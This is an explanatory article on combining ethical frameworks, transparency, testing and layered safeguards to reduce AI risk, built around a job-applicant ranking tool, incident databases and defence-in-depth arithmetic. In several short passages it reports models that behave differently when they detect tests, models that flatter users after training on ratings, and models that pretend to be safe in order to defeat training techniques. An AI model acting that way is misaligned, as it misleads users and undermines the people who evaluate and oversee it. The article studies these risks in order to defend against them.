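# Reducing AI risk by combined means: ethical frameworks, transparency and responsible development practices

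## What does a combined approach to reducing AI risk consist of?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to reduce its risks in several ways at once. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants might test it for bias, make one manager responsible for it, encrypt the applicants' files and tell applicants that software ranked them. Companies that train large general-purpose models do much the same on a larger scale. People in the field call this work responsible AI, AI governance or AI risk management, terms that overlap in meaning. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses "responsible AI" for the practices and governance mechanisms meant to make systems safe, fair, beneficial and able to perform as intended.

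The reason to combine measures is that none is reliable alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, current risk-management techniques have flaws, but layering them can give much stronger protection. Engineers call this defence in depth. How much protection the layers provide together is an empirical question.

### Harm, risk and mitigation

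Harm is actual damage to people, property or institutions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the main kinds in its definition of an AI incident: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A qualified applicant who loses an interview because a hiring tool marks her down for her age has been harmed. Before the employer switched the tool on, there was only a risk of that harm.

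Risk is the chance of a harm combined with how severe it would be. A mitigation is any measure meant to lower either one, which is also how Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, use the word. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a fault in the ranking tool has a 2% chance each year of wrongly rejecting 1,000 people. The expected harm is 20 wrongful rejections a year. A test that halves the chance of the fault reduces this to 10, and so does a recruiter's review that reinstates half of the wrongly rejected applicants after a fault. The formula is limited because it gives the same result for a rare failure that affects 1,000 people at once and a steady 20 errors a year, though they need quite different safeguards, and because nobody knows the probability of many AI harms.

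An organisation can accept some risks without mitigating them. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a paper on writing risk policies for generative AI, describes an assessment step for deciding whether to act on a risk or accept it. How much risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, which ethical frameworks can help answer. An ethical framework is a set of stated principles, sometimes with procedures for applying them, meant to guide how people develop AI. For example, a principle of fairness gives an employer a reason to care if its hiring tool ranks women lower than men, but without a procedure, the employer still has to decide how large the gap must be before someone switches the tool off.

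### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency means making information about a system or its developer available to someone outside the team that built it. The word refers to three different things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

Transparency about the developer covers who decides on releases, what safety commitments the company has made and how it handles reports of trouble. Transparency about the model usually comes through a model card or system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its intended use, tests, limits and safeguards. Transparency about a single decision or output means telling a person that AI played a part in it and why the result came out as it did. Stanford HAI lists this kind separately, as explainability, and gives the example of a fraud-detection tool that explains to a merchant in plain language why it flagged a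 transaction and what to do next.

One kind of transparency cannot replace another. A rejected job applicant who reads a good model card still does not know why she was rejected. An accurate explanation of her rejection ("too little experience in sales") cannot show that the tool rejects women twice as often as men, because that pattern appears only across many cases. A company can also publish the membership of its ethics board without disclosing anything about her rejection or the overall pattern.

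### From principles to standards to company policies

The approach developed in stages, beginning with the many AI ethics principles that companies, governments and professional bodies issued from about 2016. The OECD's principles of 2019 were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The European Union published ethics guidelines the same year, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021. Most of these documents include fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, but they mostly don't explain how to put those values into practice.

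Risk-management standards were an attempt to fill this gap. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide with four functions. Under "Govern", an organisation sets policy and assigns responsibility. Under "Map", it works out where it will use a system and whom the system could hurt. Under "Measure", it tests and tracks those risks, and under "Manage", it decides which of them to treat and treats them. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which has the same four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI in general.

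The other main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also dates from 2023 and comes from two international standards bodies. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, records and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier can inspect that system and issue a certificate, an option NIST's framework does not include. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular model is accurate or fair.

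Also in 2023, developers of the most capable models began writing their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, each company describes how it will test these models for severe risks, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do if a model reaches a set danger level.

These strands developed in partly separate research communities, which still favour different remedies. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), papers on AI safety discuss mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and limits on a system's capabilities, while papers on AI ethics discuss impact assessments, audits of algorithms and monitoring of supply chains. Regulators have less reason to separate the two traditions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a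 framework for judging banks' use of AI. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human control, data governance, cybersecurity, testing, internal audit and reporting.

### The MIT taxonomy: four groups of measures

There is now a great deal of such guidance. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 governance documents. To organize the measures, Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, extracted all 831 distinct mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025.

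They began with four of the documents and tried several ways of sorting the measures, including by stage of risk management, by who carries the measure out, and by the risk it addresses. Combining the stage of a system's life with whether a measure acts on the technology or on people worked best. They then went through three rounds of testing the scheme on further documents and revising it. The team had hoped to leave much of the work to language models, but the models missed some measures, merged others and invented a few, so people checked the extraction and made the final classifications. The final scheme has four groups and 23 subcategories.

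| Group | What it covers | Measures proposed | Most common subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Procedures for data, testing, release, monitoring and incidents | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) |
| Governance and oversight | Who decides, and under what rules | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35), safety decision frameworks (31) |
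| Transparency and accountability | Information for outsiders, and ways to check or contest | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37), incident reporting (30) |
| Technical and security | Safeguards in the model and the computers around it | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32), content safety controls (22) |

Sixteen measures did not fit into any category. Some were broad conditions, such as "safety culture", which may matter a good deal but are hard to express as an action.

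Two government documents, NIST's profile for generative AI and a British paper on frontier AI safety, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%, so the counts partly reflect how finely two agencies divided up their advice. The labels are also loose. "Red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, covers many different methods, and "risk management" can mean almost anything a company does about a risk. In a 2023 survey of experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey.

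More fundamentally, the taxonomy counts proposals without assessing whether they work, what they cost or how they interact. A measure can be important even if few proposals cover it. Only nine of the 831, for example, concern model alignment, which means making a system follow human values and intentions. The team's first write-up, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), calls this a worrying gap because alignment matters so much for catastrophic risks. The 13 documents also deal mainly with developers of the most advanced systems and are less useful to an employer, a regulator or a job applicant.

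A list drawn from guidance also leaves out much of what happens when something goes wrong. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 incident entries in three public databases, with each entry represented by one news article. They had to add four groups to the MIT scheme to describe these responses: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market remedies, and denial. Depending on the database, between 77% and 81% of the entries they could classify contained at least one type of response missing from the original scheme. News coverage exaggerates the difference because it reports lawsuits but few engineering fixes. Denial is a response rather than a mitigation, and it can prolong the harm by delaying a correction.

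### A hiring tool from data collection to retirement

The table applies the four groups of measures to one example, a company that builds a tool to rank job applicants and sells it to employers. For each stage of the tool's life, the table gives one measure from each group, followed by the harm it should prevent. Several measures adapt examples in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*.

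| Stage | Governance and oversight | Technical and security | Operational process | Transparency and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Rights impact assessment: exclusion of disabled applicants | Encryption of stored CVs: identity theft | Check of past hiring decisions for bias: repetition of old discrimination | Notice to the people in the data: use of their files without their knowledge |
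| Building | Largest acceptable gap between groups, fixed in advance: release of a tool known to discriminate | Block on inputs that stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes: indirect discrimination | Limits on who may alter the training data: rejections due to a careless or malicious change | Model card naming suitable jobs: rejections in jobs the tool cannot judge |
| Testing | Committee with power to veto release: wrongful rejections after a rushed launch | Filter for hidden instructions in CVs: honest applicants losing places to cheats | Outside audit of selection rates: unequal treatment of women or minorities | Published test results: employers buying a tool that fails their applicants |
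| Launch | Human review of every rejection: jobs lost to plain machine error | No score for applications unlike the training data: arbitrary ranking of unusual careers | Trial in one office: one error reaching thousands of people | Reasons and a route of appeal: mistakes that nobody can contest |
| Use | Confidential channel for staff concerns: known faults that continue in silence | Security updates: tampering with rankings | Monthly check of selection rates: bias that appears as applicants change | Incident reports to the vendor and regulator: the same failure at other employers |
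| Retirement | Named owner for open complaints: applicants left without redress | Deletion of model copies and passwords: leaks from an abandoned system | Timetable for deleting CVs: later misuse of personal data | Notice to employers that support has ended: rejections by an outdated tool |

Many of these measures work only in combination. Suppose that in testing the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. An auditor can report the ratio of 0.6, but the report has no effect unless someone set a limit beforehand and a committee can block the release. The cause of the disparity may lie in the training data. If managers used to pass over people with career breaks, a model trained on their decisions will score such people lower. Because more women than men take career breaks, deleting the "sex" column from the data does not remove the problem.

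Measures to reduce risk can conflict with each other. Stanford HAI reports studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness. In hiring, an employer that does not record applicants' ethnicity, out of respect for their privacy, cannot calculate selection rates by ethnicity. Human review also takes time. With 5,000 applicants for ten posts, reviewing every rejection carefully uses up most of the time the tool was bought to save, and a quick review may be only a formality.

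A combined approach also involves deciding who is responsible for what. The vendor trained the model, the employer runs it, and each may expect the other to watch for problems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

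Retiring a system gets the least attention, and none of the 23 MIT subcategories deals with it. When the tool is retired, deleting the applicants' files quickly protects their privacy, but a rejected applicant who later brings a discrimination claim needs the records of how the tool ranked her.

### How many organisations have such policies

Stanford HAI ran the AI Index survey with the consulting firm McKinsey. Like most large surveys of the subject, it relies on companies' own answers, and it leaves out China. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Asked what influenced their practice, 60% named the EU's data-protection regulation, 36% ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% the NIST framework. The share naming the OECD principles fell from 21% to 16%. More organisations gave responsibility for AI governance mainly to dedicated AI governance staff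 (17%, up from 14%), and the share with no responsible department fell from 9% to 5%.

A company that has a policy may not have fully carried it out. On a maturity scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means that a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place, the average was 2.3. A quarter of respondents credited their policies with fewer incidents, up from 17% the year before. Yet the share of organisations reporting any AI incident stayed at 8%, and among those that had incidents, half had three to five, compared with 30% in 2024. The survey cannot establish whether the policies helped, because it did not track whether written rules changed how people worked, whether that changed the AI systems, and whether those changes reduced harm.

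The companies also addressed some risks much more often than others. In 2025, 71% were actively working to reduce inaccuracy and 61% to reduce cybersecurity risks. The share working on equity and fairness, the main worry with a tool that ranks job applicants, fell to 22% from 29% a year earlier.

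## How can anyone tell whether a safeguard reduces harm?

For a written rule to reduce harm, the rule has to exist, staff have to follow it, the AI system or the way people use it has to change, and that change has to leave fewer people hurt, or hurt less badly. This four-step sequence is called the outcome chain. The table applies it to one rule, a limit on how far a hiring tool's recommendation rates for men and women may differ.

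| Step | What happens with the hiring tool | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The employer writes down the largest acceptable gap | Read the policy |
| Conduct | A manager checks the rates every month and reports breaches | Inspect the logs and interview staff |
| System | The vendor retrains the tool and the gap narrows | Run the old and new versions on the same CVs |
| Harm | Fewer qualified women lose interviews | Follow what happens to applicants |

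The chain can break at any link. For example, the manager may be too busy to run the checks, or the vendor may refuse to retrain the tool. If each of the three links after the document held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of written rules would reduce harm (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, so an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

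### Most evaluations stop early

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people evaluate checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software for measuring bias. They chose 27 tools of varied kinds from a list of 243 and read 37 publications about the chosen tools. Most of the evaluations tested usability (how easily practitioners could work with the tool), typically with a few people in a workshop or interview. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using the tool and its intended outcome.

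The search took place in late 2022, the sample was not random, and companies' internal evaluations were unavailable, so the exact proportion means little. The distinction between usability and effectiveness still matters, because a tool can be easy to use and change nothing. Some of these tools are meant to interrupt people's habits, so fitting smoothly into existing work is a doubtful test of their success.

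Newer studies describe similar gaps. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a study of an AI agent in electronic health records, notes that healthcare has many governance frameworks but little data from running them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports 234 documented public-sector AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean and almost no evaluation of them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, points out that an agency can fulfil all its internal duties without the person affected ever learning that the agency used AI.

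### Documents, surveys and laboratory experiments

The easiest method is to score documents against a checklist, which lets a small team compare many countries or companies. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI mainly scored whether a country had a framework and how enforceable it was. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the second edition also checks for a body to carry out the framework, a budget and arrangements for monitoring. This is an improvement, but a budget estimate in a policy shows only planned spending. Scores for companies' transparency or safety promises have the same limit when they are based only on published documents.

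Surveys and interviews can reveal whether staff follow a rule and why they ignore it, but they rely on people's accounts of their own conduct, which are often favourable. For instance, companies in Stanford HAI's survey credited their policies with fewer incidents, but this was their opinion about cause and effect. Staff may also be busy with governance work that changes nothing. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of NIST's framework, found that the value of such work depended partly on whether it reached people with the authority to make decisions and correct the system. Interviewers can check this by asking when a safeguard last stopped a release and requesting the record.

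In a laboratory experiment, researchers give people the same task with and without a safeguard. They might warn half of a group of recruiters that the tool is unreliable for unusual careers, then have everyone rank the same CVs. If the warned recruiters correct more of the tool's mistakes, the warning can work. The experiment doesn't show whether it still works after six months, with 5,000 applicants and a deadline. Berman and colleagues found that evaluators often described their tasks or participants as "real world" without specifying which workplaces they meant.

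### Comparisons in actual use

A randomised trial can test whether adopting a safeguard in the workplace reduces harm. An employer with 200 branches could draw lots to decide which 100 get a new safeguard. Because the branches are chosen by chance, a large enough difference in wrongful rejections between the two groups afterwards is good evidence that the safeguard caused it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes problems particular to trials involving AI. Its 33 guidelines concern trials of access to AI, but most of the problems also apply to trials of safeguards. People in the comparison group may gain access to whatever is being tested, or the vendor may update the model during the trial. A result for one model version, task and group of users may not hold for others.

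Researchers may also measure what is easy to score and miss what matters. *End-to-End Evaluation* cites a trial with 238 physicians that compared two AI systems for writing clinical notes. The trial focused on efficiency and noted occasional inaccuracies, but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them.

The number of people a trial needs is another obstacle. Suppose a fault causes one applicant in 1,000 to be wrongly rejected, and a safeguard halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 47,000 applicants in each group. The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 80,000. Assigning whole branches instead of individual applicants usually raises it further. It would also be unethical for an employer to withhold a protection it already knows to work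 in order to run a trial.

Before-and-after comparisons are much easier. The employer counts wrongful rejections, adds a safeguard and counts again. But other things change as well, such as the applicants, the vacancies and the model. Organisations also tend to add safeguards just after an unusually bad spell, when the numbers would probably have improved anyway.

In a natural experiment, circumstances provide the comparison group. For example, one region might start requiring human review of automated rejections while a similar region does not. If wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000 applicants in the region with the rule and from 30 to 26 in the other, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 6 per 1,000, which is the first region's fall of 10 minus the fall of 4 that happened without the rule. This assumes that wrongful rejections would have changed by the same amount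 in both regions if neither had the rule. If employers in one region also switched to a better tool that year, the estimate would be wrong. The method suits laws because governments rarely assign them at random.

### Tests of the system

Testers can also examine the AI directly by giving the same inputs to versions with and without a safeguard. This comparison gives the clearest evidence of whether the system changed, and it is quick to repeat. *End-to-End Evaluation* describes a process in which monitoring detects a problem, engineers change the agent, and a controlled experiment measures the effect of the change.

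A safeguard that does well in testing may not do as well in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and they sometimes behave differently when they can tell.

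Even an accurate test of a model's behaviour does not establish whether that behaviour leads to harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates the process of manipulation, in which a model uses manipulative tactics, from its outcome for the person. Developers can measure the tactics reliably before release, but they need evidence that tactics and outcomes correlate to predict outcomes from tactics. Tests for many ethical principles are even less developed. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found that most existing measures cover only a few principles, and that there are no clear criteria for what score indicates a hazard.

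### How incident databases collect cases

The most obvious way to study harm is to count it, and other industries have learned much by doing so. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) gives the example of car regulation. About 50,000 people died on US roads in 1966. The death toll helped shift attention from preventing every collision to building cars that protect people in a crash, with seat belts and airbags.

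AI has no official count of that kind, and the main public databases rely on news coverage. Volunteers submit media reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether AI played enough of a part to include each case. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect cases from news in several languages. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while the OECD monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

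For a harm to appear in these figures, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved and make it public. A news outlet usually has to cover it, and a volunteer or the software has to find the article. Many harms drop out along the way, and some kinds drop out more than others:

- **Place.** In AIAAIC, another public database, 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.
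- **Speed.** Some databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually rarely appear, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency on a chatbot as an example.
- **Volunteers.** *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the number of articles attached to an incident often depends on one prolific submitter. One of them described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting, or when time ran out.
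- **Novelty.** Public interest in AI raises the number of reports, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may lose interest in ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects and suspects that under-reporting is much the larger.

The entries also tend to be brief. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to classify incidents but rarely enough to work out which safeguard failed.

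### Why raw counts mislead

A count of reports mixes together how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of the harm gets reported. Separating them takes a simple formula:

incidents per use = reports ÷ (share of incidents reported × number of uses)

In a hypothetical example, incident reports about a system rise from 200 to 300 in a year, while use doubles and a new hotline raises the share of incidents that people report from 10% to 20%.

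| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 300 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 2,000 | 750 |

Reports rose by half, yet the system became much safer per use. This conclusion depends heavily on the share of incidents that are reported, which is unknown for most AI harms. If that share had dropped to 5% in the second year, the same 300 reports would mean 6,000 incidents, or 3,000 per million uses, and the system would have become more dangerous.

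Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They asked how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025.

For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated number of US chatbot users, which gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful response rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they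 estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use fell.

This estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations. The researchers applied the harmful share from those tests to all conversations of this kind and to every chatbot, so the fall is in effect OpenAI's test result, weighted by traffic. The estimate also measures what chatbots wrote, and nobody counted injuries. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the researchers judged the data too weak to classify the trend, which is sensible because a lack of data on a harm does not mean the harm is absent.

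### Harms too rare to count

Counting incidents doesn't work for disasters that may never have happened. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses an AI system to cause a mass-casualty attack, and a safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years with no attack is 0.99^10, or about 90%, without the safeguard and about 95% with it. Ten years with no attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the safeguard worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1% would take about 300 years with no attack, and neither the technology nor its users could change during that time.

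Analysts instead study how such a disaster could happen. In threat modelling, they map the steps, such as finding a method, getting materials, making a weapon and releasing it, and ask where AI would help and where a safeguard would interrupt them. Probabilistic risk assessment adds a probability to each step. If three necessary steps have chances of 10%, 20% and 5%, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all three succeed is 0.1%. A safeguard that halves any one of these chances also halves the overall chance.

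Some of those probabilities come from red-teaming the safeguards and others from expert forecasts, and all of them are unreliable. Red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what tools they have and how many attempts they make, and forecasts of unprecedented events have no track record. An analyst can also miss a path altogether. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

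### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that staff catch users who keep trying, and that thieves cannot steal the model and remove its filters. It would then support each claim with evidence, such as red-team results or a security review.

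This format makes gaps easier to find. A critic can accept the test results for the filters and still object that the testers spent only two weeks on them, or that nobody checked the model in other languages. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method for checking whether the argument is logically valid, how well the evidence supports it and what risks remain. It also warns that the arguments may not be purely deductive, so the conclusion can still be in doubt even when there is good evidence for every claim.

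A safety case needs updating when the system changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the foundations of existing safety cases for advanced AI and, drawing on longer experience in other safety-critical fields, calls for them to cover a system's whole life. However, a safety case is only as good as its evidence, and the company that wants to release the model often writes the case.

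### When the number becomes the goal

Most of these measures are proxies for something harder to observe, and people can improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. Suppose an employer pays its vendor a bonus once the tool recommends women at 80% of the rate for men. The vendor could earn the bonus by correcting the training data, or by adding some women to the bottom of the recommended list, where recruiters never look. The second method would improve the ratio without getting more women interviews. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

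Incident counts are especially easy to spoil in this way, because a manager who has to keep the number low can discourage staff from reporting incidents. AI training has the same problem. Developers use human raters' approval as a stand-in for the quality of a model's answers, and Bengio and colleagues report that models trained this way sometimes flatter users instead. An organisation can make its measures harder to spoil by keeping some test cases secret and by having someone with no stake in the result check final outcomes, such as who got an interview.

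### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk-management practices work in the real world "remains limited". They say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to know how much the practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies apply them. The gaps they list include how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and how far anyone can reduce them outside a test.

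Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but the damage may come before there is conclusive evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting when the potential harms are severe. It would defer work on some other risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them. This plan relies partly on AI not usually improving in large, sudden jumps, so a surprise jump would undermine it.

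*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It recommends that the first AI rules aim to produce evidence, and proposes 15 regulatory goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise argues that carefully designed policy can speed up scientific understanding.

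This is a strong argument for cheap measures such as incident reporting, which are useful even if a risk turns out to be small. It helps less with expensive decisions, such as whether to hold back a model that might enable an attack, because incident reports would arrive only after the release. For measures in between, governments can start a rule at different times in different places so that researchers can compare the results as a natural experiment.

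## Do several layers of safeguard add up?

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, or layered safeguards. They have reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and an emergency plan in case both fail. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI researchers used to look for one dependable solution, but layering now seems to be more common.

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Bengio and colleagues apply this picture to AI and compare the slices to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections although none works every time. They expect layers to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. Layers may help less with broad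 social effects such as job losses, which can happen even when AI works as intended.

### The layers around a general-purpose model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The table lists the main layers that could prevent the harm.

| Layer | What it stops | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The model learning dangerous knowledge in the first place | Harmful material is hard to find in huge datasets, and removing it can cost useful knowledge |
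| Training | Harmful answers from a model that has the knowledge, because it learns to refuse | Human raters make mistakes, and attackers keep finding requests the developer did not train for |
| Input and output filters | Dangerous requests before they reach the model, and dangerous answers before they reach the user | Filters need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them |
| Usage monitoring | Users who keep trying, and agents that go beyond their instructions | Some misuse looks harmless, and closing accounts can block legitimate safety research |
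| Limits on access | Use of risky abilities by people the developer has not vetted, and agents reaching systems they do not need | Limits also prevent some useful work |
| Security | Theft of the model, after which a thief could remove its safeguards | It cannot help once the developer has published the model |
| Incident response | Further damage after something has gone wrong | Someone has to notice the problem first |

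Filters, usage monitoring and access limits can all fail at once because they depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. None of them works on a copy run elsewhere, which becomes possible if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or the developer publishes them. Data selection gives more lasting protection because the model never learned the dangerous material left out of its training. Bengio and colleagues report that it can make published models harder to modify for harmful use. Controls outside the AI industry also still work. For example, a supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous biological materials can stop an attacker whatever model the attacker used.

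### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose three layers of safeguard each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the others more likely, 0.1% of those requests get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three layers miss the same requests, 10% get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

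Dung and Mai make the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, they still all fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a server crash that turns off both the filters and the monitoring. Let p be the share of dangerous requests that each layer misses, and b the share of those misses that have a cause common to all the layers. For three layers:

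share that gets through ≈ b·p + ((1 − b)·p)³

The term b·p covers common-cause failures, which pass every layer. The cubed term covers requests that all three layers miss for separate reasons. Reliability engineers use a similar formula, the beta-factor model, for equipment such as backup pumps. The table shows some results when each layer misses 10%.

| Safeguards | Dangerous requests that get through |
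|---|---|
| Three layers with no common cause (b = 0) | 0.1% |
| Three layers, b = 0.2 | 2.05% |
| Four similar layers, b = 0.2 | 2.00% |
| Three layers, b = 0.1 | 1.07% |
| Three layers, b = 0.2, plus an unrelated layer that misses 30% | 0.6% |

If only a fifth of the failures have a common cause, about twenty times as many dangerous requests get through as when failures are independent. Adding a fourth similar layer hardly helps, because it fails along with the others. Halving the share of failures with a common cause nearly halves the number of dangerous requests that get through. In this example, adding an unrelated layer helps even more, although it misses three times as many requests as each of the others.

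The formula assumes that every layer has the same miss rate and that a common cause defeats all of them, but a real fault might defeat only two out of three. The value of 0.2 for b is also only an illustration. A developer could estimate b for its own system by running every test request through every layer, even after one layer blocks it, and counting how often the layers miss the same requests.

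Layers can also fail together without any single fault. Suppose nine in ten dangerous requests are easy to recognise, and each layer misses 1% of them. The rest are so unlike the training data that each layer misses 91% of them. Each layer misses 10% overall, but three layers together let through about 7.5%, almost all of them unusual.

Attackers can try again, which makes small miss rates matter more. If 2% of attempts get through, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If only 0.1% get through, the chance is about 5%. Usage monitoring can therefore help even when filters are good, because closing an account after a few suspicious requests limits the number of attempts.

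Extra layers can also block more harmless requests. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of the others, three layers block about 6% and five block about 10%. A developer that keeps adding similar layers may annoy its customers more than it hinders attackers.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

Dung and Mai examined which safety techniques are likely to fail together. They checked seven ways of training or designing safe models against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share human goals. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three shared five of the seven weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model pretended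 to be safe.

Debate and representation engineering seemed to complement each other. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. In representation engineering, researchers adjust the internal patterns that drive a model's behaviour. Under six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two techniques should still work. The exception is a model that behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously in new situations.

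Dung and Mai based these ratings on reasoning, not experiments, and they knew of no leading model trained through debate. They say researchers should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from the others, even over more reliable techniques that fail under the same conditions.

The same reasoning also supports combining technical layers with institutional ones. Wording that gets past a model's own safeguards might also get past its filters, but it has no effect on a supplier who vets customers or a committee that can stop a release. Institutional layers can still fail together, though. A launch deadline can shorten testing, overload the monitoring team and rush the committee in the same week. A company could make the committee less vulnerable to that pressure by choosing members whose pay does not depend on the launch.

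### How well the layers have held

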